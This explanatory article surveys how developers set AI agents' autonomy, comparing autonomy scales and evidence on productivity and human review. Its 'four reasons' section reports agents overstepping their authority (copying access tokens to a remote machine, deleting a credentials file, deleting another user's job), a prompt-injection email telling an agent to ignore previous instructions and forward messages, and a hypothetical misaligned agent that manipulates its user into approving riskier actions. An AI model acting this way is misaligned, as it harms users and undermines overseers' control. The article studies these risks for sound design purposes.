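# Choosing how much autonomy to give AI agents

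## What it means to set an agent's autonomy

An AI agent uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as running code, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. A developer sets the agent's autonomy by choosing where it falls between asking a person before every action and working alone for hours. This choice matters more than it did when AI systems mostly drafted text, because agents now change files, databases and accounts that other people depend on.

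### Agents and tool calls

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which advises organisations that deploy agents. But most definitions share a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes it in *Trustworthy agents in practice*: the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. A single action within that loop is a tool call.

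Suppose a research group shares a computing cluster, and one member types "cancel my job" to an agent with access to it. The agent makes one tool call to list the running jobs, picks the one whose name looks closest, and makes another to delete it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this case, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents, and notes that the job could have belonged to somebody else. Listing the jobs was harmless, but deleting one might have lost a colleague days of computation, and the user hadn't specified which job to delete.

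Anthropic breaks an agent into four parts, and a change to any of them could have prevented this. A better model might have checked who owned the job. The harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, could have required confirmation before any deletion. The tools could have omitted the delete command, and the environment could have hidden other people's jobs from the agent.

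### Autonomy, agency and capability

Those remedies change different things, and the terms for distinguishing them come largely from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. Agency is what the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do in its environment, which is roughly what IMDA calls "action-space". Capability is how well the agent performs tasks, whatever autonomy it has.

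They contrast two agents. The first can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and low agency. The second has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has high agency and low autonomy. Capability is separate from both. A very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and a mediocre one can reasonably run alone on a simple, well-defined task. On the cluster, withdrawing the agent's permission to delete other people's jobs would lower its agency, and requiring confirmation would lower its autonomy. A model that read the ownership field correctly would be more capable.

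Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's autonomy is a design decision and does not simply rise as models improve. They grade it in five levels by the user's role, which ranges from operator to observer.

A developer can turn these dials separately, but that does not mean every combination is sensible. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that autonomy and agency are coupled in practice. The more an agent works alone, the less chance a person has to correct its errors, so its permissions ought to shrink to what the model can handle reliably by itself. They illustrate the point with four configurations:

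| Configuration | Agency | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Low | Low | A person pastes in a document and carries the summary elsewhere by hand |
| Supertool | High | Low | A person triggers each database update or formal notice, and the agent executes it |
| Autonomous monitor | Read-only | High | The agent scans new legislation continuously and posts briefings to an internal dashboard |
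| Transformative agent | High | High | The agent carries out a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step |

Safin and Balta regard the supertool and the autonomous monitor as workable even under strict regulation, and the transformative agent as the most valuable and the hardest to deploy. Their argument is conceptual, with worked examples from public administration, and they say the curves they draw through the space assume no formal relationship. The argument's logic is still hard to fault. They add that the autonomy setting determines whether somebody must approve an action, but does not change whether the action can be undone, so requiring approval for a deletion does not make it reversible.

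### Why the choice is a trade-off

Developers don't require human approval for every action because involving a person has drawbacks, most obviously the time it takes. Someone who must approve forty commands, for example, has not delegated very much. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, observes that oversight can undermine an agent's core value proposition, its ability to operate autonomously.

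Supervising an agent also takes attention, which is limited. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users must pursue their own goals while supervising a system that produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully read them. They also argue that long use of automated systems wears down the skills that supervision requires. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that approval requests can make review worse when they come too often or under time pressure. If that is right, adding more checks can weaken oversight, and a developer cannot treat maximum supervision as the safe default.

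Leaving the person out also creates risks. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that hallucinates an inventory figure at the start of a task. Later steps rely on that figure, and the company reorders far too much or far too little stock. A person who checked the figure early on might have stopped the sequence.

Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and nobody corrects it, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes its own. Agents sometimes do fix their errors, which lowers the figure. One error can also cause the next, as in the inventory case, and then counting errors understates the damage.

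A person's involvement does not always improve the result. Feng and colleagues point out that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. They still think the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

### Before, during and after the work

A developer who wants a person involved has to decide whether that person approves an action before it happens, monitors the agent while it works, or reviews the result afterwards. In the cluster case, an agent that needed approval would show the user the job's name and owner and wait. With monitoring, the user would watch the agent's activity and could interrupt if they noticed the wrong name in time. With review, the user would learn from a summary that the job was already gone.

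In practice, overseeing an agent before it acts can involve more than approving individual commands. A user can also approve a whole plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. As earlier research would suggest, the developers monitored agents in real time and reviewed their work afterwards. They also did a good deal of work before the agent acted, configuring what it may do and planning the task with it. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the study deliberately sought out heavy users, so its findings don't show how common each practice is.

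How much power a person has over an agent depends on when they step in. Approval before an action can prevent harm but holds up the work. Monitoring during the work lets it continue but requires someone's sustained attention. Review afterwards interrupts least. It suits work that people can inspect and reverse, such as a draft or a proposed code change, but is poorly suited to deletions and payments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action.

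### Who sets it

So far "the developer" has meant whoever decides how much autonomy an agent gets, but four parties usually share that decision: the model developer, the product developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, and the user.

Claude Code is an example of how these layers combine. As the model developer, Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming. As the product developer, it also chooses the default mode. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default in August for individual and team plans, in which an automated reviewer, a separate AI model, allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. A company that deploys Claude Code can set a different default for its staff or turn auto mode off. Users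 can change modes with a keystroke unless their company has restricted the choice.

The autonomy that results may not match what any one party intended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the autonomy that agents exercise as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. This differs from Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision because they are describing the latitude that a design permits, while Anthropic is describing how much of that latitude people and models use at a given time.

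The product developer's share in setting autonomy seems to matter a good deal, and some of the better evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study gave harmless tasks to four coding agents and recorded how often each did something outside the scope of the request. With the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, and the more permissive products had higher ones. The model developer's share matters too, since changing the model inside a single product moved the rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points. These are not rates for everyday work, because the benchmark includes only scenarios with traps that a careless agent would trigger. The products also differ in more than their permission design. Still, these limits are unlikely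 to account for the whole gap between products running the same model.

The user's wording mattered too. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's rate on matched scenarios rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

When several parties share control of an agent, each can easily blame the others for a failure. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the model more reliable. The system deployer (their term for both the product developer and the deploying organisation) could have required explicit approval. The user could have withheld purchasing authority, and even the airline could have insisted on a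 human's consent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that no single actor can ensure an agent's reliability and security. Mitchell and colleagues complain that in practice oversight falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to provide it.

### Four reasons an agent does harm

Supervision is meant to catch dangerous actions. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take one: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

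An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported about its GPT-5.6 Sol model. A user had asked the agent only to keep a job running, but when the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. Lim and Neo distinguish this from scheming or sabotage, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. Because an overeager agent is trying to help, its reasoning reads like ordinary problem-solving, which makes overeagerness hard to detect.

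An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might believe that a database is for testing when other people rely on it, or that a job with a familiar name belongs to its user. Telling an agent to ask when in doubt is of limited help here, because an agent that has misread the situation may not be in doubt.

Overeager actions and honest mistakes are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager, whatever the agent believed, if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorised and either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory, and three of the four products delete an old-looking file that holds the only copy of some production credentials. This is overeager by their definition, but if the agent thought the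 file was rubbish, Anthropic's scheme might equally call it an honest mistake.

In a prompt injection, an outside attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, hoping to divert it from its user's task. For example, an agent searching an inbox might open an email in which the attacker tells it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The danger grows with agency as much as with autonomy. Anthropic notes that a more open environment gives attackers more ways in, and that more tools let them do more damage.

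An agent built on a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in spring 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. This is the company's own account of its models. Feng and colleagues describe how such a case could unfold: an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's notices that the user has stopped reading approval requests, and gradually persuades the user to allow riskier actions. Approval would then offer little protection, because the agent would choose what to show the user and how to describe it.

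## Scales that grade autonomy

Researchers have proposed many numbered scales for how much autonomy an agent has. Some grade what the user does, others grade what the agent can do alone, and a few add a second number for what the agent has the power to change.

### Undersea robots and cars

Most of these scales descend from one that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, in a study of people operating undersea robots remotely. It has ten levels, from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the computer completes the task without help. In between, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the person approves, and near the top it acts first and reports afterwards. A coding agent that asks permission for each command is about halfway up the scale.

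Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split this scale into four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. For example, a coding agent might read any file freely but wait for permission to edit one. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can give operators new coordination tasks.

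The scale for cars is probably the most familiar. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from no driving automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. Its explanatory notes are more useful for thinking about agents than the levels themselves. A level applies to the feature the driver has engaged, not to the vehicle, so one car can offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 automated parking.

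The manufacturer assigns each level according to what it designed the feature to do, because no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. For example, a Level 3 feature is designed for a person to take over when asked, and it remains Level 3 even if that person falls asleep while it is driving. SAE International also stresses that the numbers are labels rather than scores, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2, and there is no Level 2.5.

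### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. To show that autonomy can vary while the model, tools and request stay the same, they describe one agent at all five levels. Its model can operate a computer through the graphical interface, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

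| User's role | Who plans | When the agent contacts the user | Control the user keeps | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | When the user calls on it, or to offer a suggestion | Runs the whole workflow | High-stakes expert work, or learning a skill |
| Collaborator | Both | Often, and the user contacts it often too | Can edit the plan and the output, and take over any step | Work the agent can't do reliably in full, or that the user wants a hand in |
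| Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | When it wants expertise, preferences or direction | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over | Longer tasks that depend on the user's knowledge or taste |
| Approver | The agent | When it is stuck, lacks credentials or needs sign-off | Can choose in advance which actions need approval, then allow or refuse them | Many small decisions with low stakes |
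| Observer | The agent | Never | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | Closed environments such as simulations, or material the user can't follow |

A user in the operator role does the research and uses the agent for help. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers completions when the user opens a code editor to plot data. The user alone decides to read reports before looking at data.

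A user acting as a collaborator edits a draft plan. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The user and agent work in parallel and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it reports the problem, and the user decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its share of the work.

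When the user is a consultant, the agent leads. It proposes a broad review of the literature, a closer reading of a few works, a set of research questions and a search for data that might answer them. The user wants to see the questions before any quantitative work begins, so the agent drops the data search from its plan. Later it asks the user which areas to explore further and whether its references are right. The user can have the agent redo a step but can't take over the step themselves.

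A user in the approver role also sees a plan, but only for information. Before the work starts, the user specifies which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then chooses its own sources and datasets, and interrupts the user only for things like the key to an analysis tool. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to work without one. When choosing a format for the report, the agent might ask a consultant what the report needs to do, but it would show an approver a bullet-pointed format it had already picked and wait for a yes or no.

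An observer sends the request and gets back a finished report with code and figures. The agent revises its own plan whenever it meets an obstacle.

The comparison is persuasive because the model and tools stay the same throughout. But the example is low-stakes, since a poor report wastes little more than the user's time. If the task were procurement, the observer's agent would be spending money, and nobody could tell that from the user's role.

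Other frameworks have nevertheless used the five roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to help classify the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, and Safin and Balta adapt them for public administration.

### What other scales count

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) names its levels after the AI's role, not the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which compares the scales, lists these levels as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, which Morris and colleagues use to mean a fully autonomous system. "Consultant" has a different meaning on Feng and colleagues' scale, where it refers to a person and the agent is in charge, than on Morris and colleagues' scale, where it refers to an AI that does substantial work but only when a person calls on it. Anyone who describes a "consultant-level" system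 should say which scale they mean.

Morris and colleagues also expect the higher levels to become possible as AI systems become more capable. They list risks for each level. For example, people who use AI as a tool may rely on it too much and lose their writing skills, and AI in the expert role could displace workers on a large scale.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grades it from A.0 to A.5. An agent with restricted autonomy (A.1) can do a single task by itself. One with intermediate autonomy (A.3) can do most tasks but needs input on critical decisions, and one with full autonomy (A.5) can do all tasks without oversight.

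These definitions combine an agent's ability with how closely someone supervises it, and the two can vary independently. If a developer makes a very able agent ask before every step, Feng and colleagues would put it at or near the bottom of their scale. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the same agent would fit the description of ability at a high level but the description of oversight at a low one.

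*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grades agents by how much control people cede to them. An agent's level rises as users provide less input and developers write less of the code that determines its behaviour. This scale is closer to Feng and colleagues' approach, but it treats each step up as a loss of control, while they treat it as a trade-off.

### How far capability limits the choice

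Feng and colleagues' central claim is that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil offer a practical test. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the company, describe how it gives each system two grades. Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets an upper bound on its autonomy. They then choose an allowed level at or below that bound, based on the potential impact, whether people could reverse the system's actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the system needs a redesign.

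One system finds and repairs gaps in live drilling data. It can pursue that goal without step-by-step supervision, but a careless repair can corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person approves consequential actions. The other system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can act under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source and wrongly sized equipment is permanent once a crew has installed it in a well.

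In both cases ExxonMobil set the autonomy one level below the system's capability. This supports half of the claim, since it shows that a company can give a system less autonomy than it can handle, which few people would doubt. It leaves open the harder question of whether a developer can sensibly give an agent more autonomy than its capability seems to warrant.

The two frameworks disagree about how capability should limit autonomy. Feng and colleagues would let a mediocre agent run alone if the task is simple enough. Zheng and colleagues set a maximum autonomy for every capability level, with the lowest for systems that only recognise patterns, although they also write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope. Feng and colleagues' view seems more convincing, since spam filters only recognise patterns and have sorted mail unattended for decades. A system's autonomy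 should still have a limit, but that limit depends on how the system's ability compares with the demands of a particular task, so a single capability grade can't set it.

The maximum autonomy suitable for a task also depends on the model. Safin and Balta point out that a task may need human sign-off with a weaker model but be safe to delegate completely to a stronger one whose errors are rare enough that human correction is no longer necessary.

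Capability also limits the middle of the scale. A developer can add or remove approval prompts before every tool call with a few lines of ordinary code. Getting an agent to consult the user at the right moment is much harder, because the agent has to recognise that moment. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, includes this ability in a scale from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, but an L3 agent must also recognise when it can't handle a situation and hand control back to a person.

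*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) applies this scale to agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and places them at L2. The agents did such tasks on their own but couldn't reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners. Newer models may well do better, but a developer who tried to build consultant-style agents on the models in the study would probably have failed.

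Feng and colleagues blur their own distinction between autonomy and capability when they propose to grade an agent by the least help it needs to pass a set of tasks. A better model would then raise the agent's level even if the design stayed the same. SAE International avoids this problem by having manufacturers assign levels, but this means trusting what the manufacturers report.

### Trouble with a single number

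Many products operate at more than one level of autonomy. Safin and Balta describe a system for a public-sector organisation that reads incoming documents, works out which office should handle each, and forwards it by email. When the classifier is confident, the system forwards the document without asking anyone, and the user is only an observer. If its confidence falls below a threshold, a human expert reviews the document first, which makes the user an approver.

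The autonomy of interactive tools varies even more. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani observes that a good day of engineering involves several levels, and that people may switch between them a few times within one task. As with cars, the grade should apply to the mode someone has engaged, not to the product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly has organisations choose autonomy for each class of task.

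The top level of Feng and colleagues' scale has a different problem. Its observer can shut the agent down but can't correct it, whereas many people who auto-approve (let actions run without approving each one) can watch the agent, interrupt it, tell it what it got wrong and let it continue. Osmani describes a user who hands over a bounded task and stays nearby, able to interrupt, and he thinks software engineering today centres on this way of working. This user isn't an observer in Feng and colleagues' sense, and isn't an approver either, because the agent doesn't wait for approval.

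The four-level scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, has a level for this user. It covers systems that act on their own unless a human stops them, and it sits between systems that need approval and systems that involve no human at all. Safin and Balta instead stretch the observer level, L5, to include a person who can intervene. That is convenient, but L5 now covers quite different designs. A company that promised never to deploy an L5 agent would rule out much more under Safin and Balta's definition than under the original.

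Scales that grade a single agent are also of limited use to someone who runs many. Suppose an agent asks for approval six times an hour and each request takes a minute to judge properly. Ten such agents would take up the user's whole hour, and an eleventh would force the user to judge some requests less carefully, even though every agent would still be at the approver level.

Osmani argues that debates about autonomy conflate how far to trust a single agent with how well a person can coordinate several. He grades coordination on its own axis, which he calls orchestration. At the low end, one agent works in one thread. In the middle, several agents work in isolation from each other. At the high end, an orchestrating agent turns a backlog into continuous work and involves a person only when something fails. His other axis, "agency", grades how independently an agent works, which Feng and colleagues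 call autonomy. At the fleet end of the spectrum in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a person supervises the whole fleet with a kill switch and no longer decides on any actions.

Feng and colleagues consider systems of several agents, but their definition of a user includes other AIs. If an orchestrating agent approves what its workers do, each worker counts as having an approver, even though no person has seen any of the requests. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) at least makes such delegation visible by reserving A4, the highest of its five levels, for agents that can pass on bounded authority to subordinates.

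*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) goes furthest in avoiding a single number. It scores a system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once while the system is working for a user and again while it is idle. It averages each set of seven scores but never combines the two averages. Scoring idle time separately is a good idea, because an agent that does nothing until called raises different concerns from one that starts projects overnight. But fourteen scores are a lot to put into a company policy. Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels partly because lawyers and risk staff have to apply them, and a scale that users find too complicated may go unused.

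### Grading agency separately

A compromise is to use two numbers, one for autonomy and one for agency. Safin and Balta do this by adding five levels of agency to the five user roles. At the first level, an agent can only reason about material it receives. At the second, it can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. At the third, it can search external sources but not change them. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft case note, and at the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

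The second number measures agency, which the research-report example left out. Users may be observers for two different agents, but an agent that reads new legislation and posts briefings is at the third level of agency, while one that files contracts is at the fifth.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a comparable measure, efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in: a simulation, the real world through human intermediaries, or the physical world directly. An agent with a small repertoire of physical actions scores E.3 on a scale that ends at E.5, as does one with wider powers that has to work through people and one with complete control of a simulation. They offer these scores as rough heuristics and say the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. The equivalences are debatable, but they illustrate how the same model can deserve very different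 treatment depending on its tools and surroundings.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* similarly separates autonomy from permission. For example, an agent may have permission to take part in a payment but only enough autonomy to propose it.

Separating the axes also clears up a common confusion about reversibility, because an action doesn't become harder to undo when an agent takes it alone. For example, limiting Zheng and colleagues' oil-field system to advice gives an engineer the chance to reject a bad recommendation about equipment. If the engineer accepts it, the wrong equipment goes into the well and is just as hard to put right as if the agent had ordered it. Zheng and colleagues write that reversibility decreases as autonomy increases, which is reasonable as an account of what their levels permit. An agent at their third level can act without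 approval if somebody can reverse the action or there is some other way to limit the damage. Agents at the fourth level may take irreversible actions, which is why that level needs a stronger justification.

This is why Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a matter of agency. To make an action reversible, a developer has to change the action itself, for instance by having the agent write to a draft that somebody can discard.

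Even then, a developer can't work out an agent's level of agency from a list of its tools alone, because the level also depends on who or what those tools affect. Safin and Balta put the document-forwarding system at the fourth level, which treats its emails as easy to undo, and note that the people who receive a misdirected item can correct the error. That makes sense when the recipients are colleagues in another office. The same tool would belong at the fifth level if it wrote to the public, since nobody can take back a confidential file once a stranger has read it.

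## Gains and harms when agents work with less supervision

A developer can place an agent on one of these scales, but choosing a level also requires evidence about what people gain and what goes wrong when they supervise less. Most of the evidence on gains comes from software development, where nearly every change leaves a record. The evidence on harms comes largely from AI companies, which mostly decide for themselves what to disclose.

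### What developers gain

An agent that needs fewer approvals can work longer without stopping. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before somebody merges them into the shared code.

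Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product and doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so either the users or their employers had chosen it. These users may already have been more productive, or had more work that an agent could do alone, such as Nuro's overnight attempts to improve a numerical score.

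Two studies of AI coding tools suggest how much this self-selection can matter. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters at one company were ahead of their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations in monthly pull requests before they adopted AI tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) checked its method on developers who had started using Docker, a software packaging tool unrelated to AI. About half a year later, those developers' commits (saved sets of code changes) were up 23% relative to those of similar developers. Some of that increase may come from Docker itself rather than from selection. Still, Anthropic's 25% gap is about what an unrelated tool can produce, so it is weak evidence that auto mode itself raises output.

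The main results from He and colleagues are more informative because they compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools. The study covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from before the announcement until April 2026. They compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

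The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Little changed when the company announced the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by the end of the period, with the rest of the doubling coming from company-wide trends. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

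The size of the effect is uncertain. Two alternative statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. The setting was also unusually favourable, because developers had no limit on AI spending. Claude Code spending rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The study measures how heavily people used AI tools, not how closely they supervised them.

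Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring autonomy. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code, they separate interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, from autonomous agents, which work on a task alone until they finish. They compare each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases, or published versions of the software, rose by only 30%.

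The 30% doesn't cover autonomous agents, so those last two figures don't show the effect of autonomous agents on both code and finished software. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers calculated no release effect for these agents because they can't release software directly. Interactive agents allow a fairer comparison. They raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

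Autonomous agents by themselves increased developers' commits by an average of 34% and their pull requests by 72%. Commits rose 105% for the least active quarter of developers but only 7% for the most active, so people who already wrote a lot of code gained little from the autonomous agents of 2025. These agents' smaller effect on commits doesn't mean that less supervision leads to less output, because many of the same developers used both kinds of agent, probably for different tasks, and newer models can do more alone.

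### Is human review the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which is low enough that more code helps only a little unless people also do more of the later work. They fitted this number to the autocomplete data alone, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

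Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work. A team that publishes once a month can double the improvements in each version without making any more releases. Data from four app marketplaces suggest that demand for apps is another limit, which faster review wouldn't remove. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't.

He and colleagues studied review under pressure more directly. The number of pull requests at their company more than tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. When people reviewed AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to get from first review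 to merging than comparable changes.

The company came to rely on less human review, so review didn't stop it from reaching its target. This may have been reasonable, since the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures can miss security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain, and the company had much less human review to catch either.

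Other evidence suggests that code often gets less review when agents write it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did happen. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review.

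Agentic tools may not be the only reason AI-assisted changes get less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

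Careful review of AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company. Human review seems to limit output mainly where organisations require it. If a team gives its agents more autonomy without adding reviewers, some of the extra work will probably go unreviewed.

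### When a person's involvement improves the result

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to worsen results on decisions and improve them on creating content, compared with the better of the two alone. It also tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worsen them when the AI was better. In most of these experiments, a person made the decision after seeing an AI system's suggestion, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

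*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on supervision, from a randomised experiment in customer service. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba assigned 647 workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an agent that handled the standardised ones. An algorithm monitored the agent and passed difficult chats to the worker, who could also take over unprompted.

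Supervised agents finished these chats 16.8% faster than people did alone, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The workers' other chats became slightly faster, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers could give those customers more attention. Delegating some work to an agent may therefore also improve the work people still do themselves.

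The results varied with how, and whether, a person became involved. The researchers compared each group of the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled alone:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customer rating | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm passed on a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
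| The algorithm passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points higher |
| The worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower, on weak evidence |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Human help preserved quality when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities. It worked poorly when the customer was already annoyed, and workers in those chats also wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in earlier, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomise the timing. The chats with annoyed customers had already gone badly, and matching can't identify which customers would have become frustrated with a human worker too. Some of the 0.93-point drop probably reflects difficult customers.

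Studies that vary how much a person participates while keeping the model the same also suggest that timing matters. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, used GPT-4.1 throughout but varied how much say the person had. More say could improve average results in coding and research, but the size of the gain differed between the two, and further increases could help less. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) kept the underlying web agent unchanged and had it ask for help only when a model predicted that the user would want to step in. Users rated this version 36.8% higher on average than the earlier one. However, they had tried the earlier version first, so familiarity may have raised the ratings, which also don't measure whether the agent did the task correctly.

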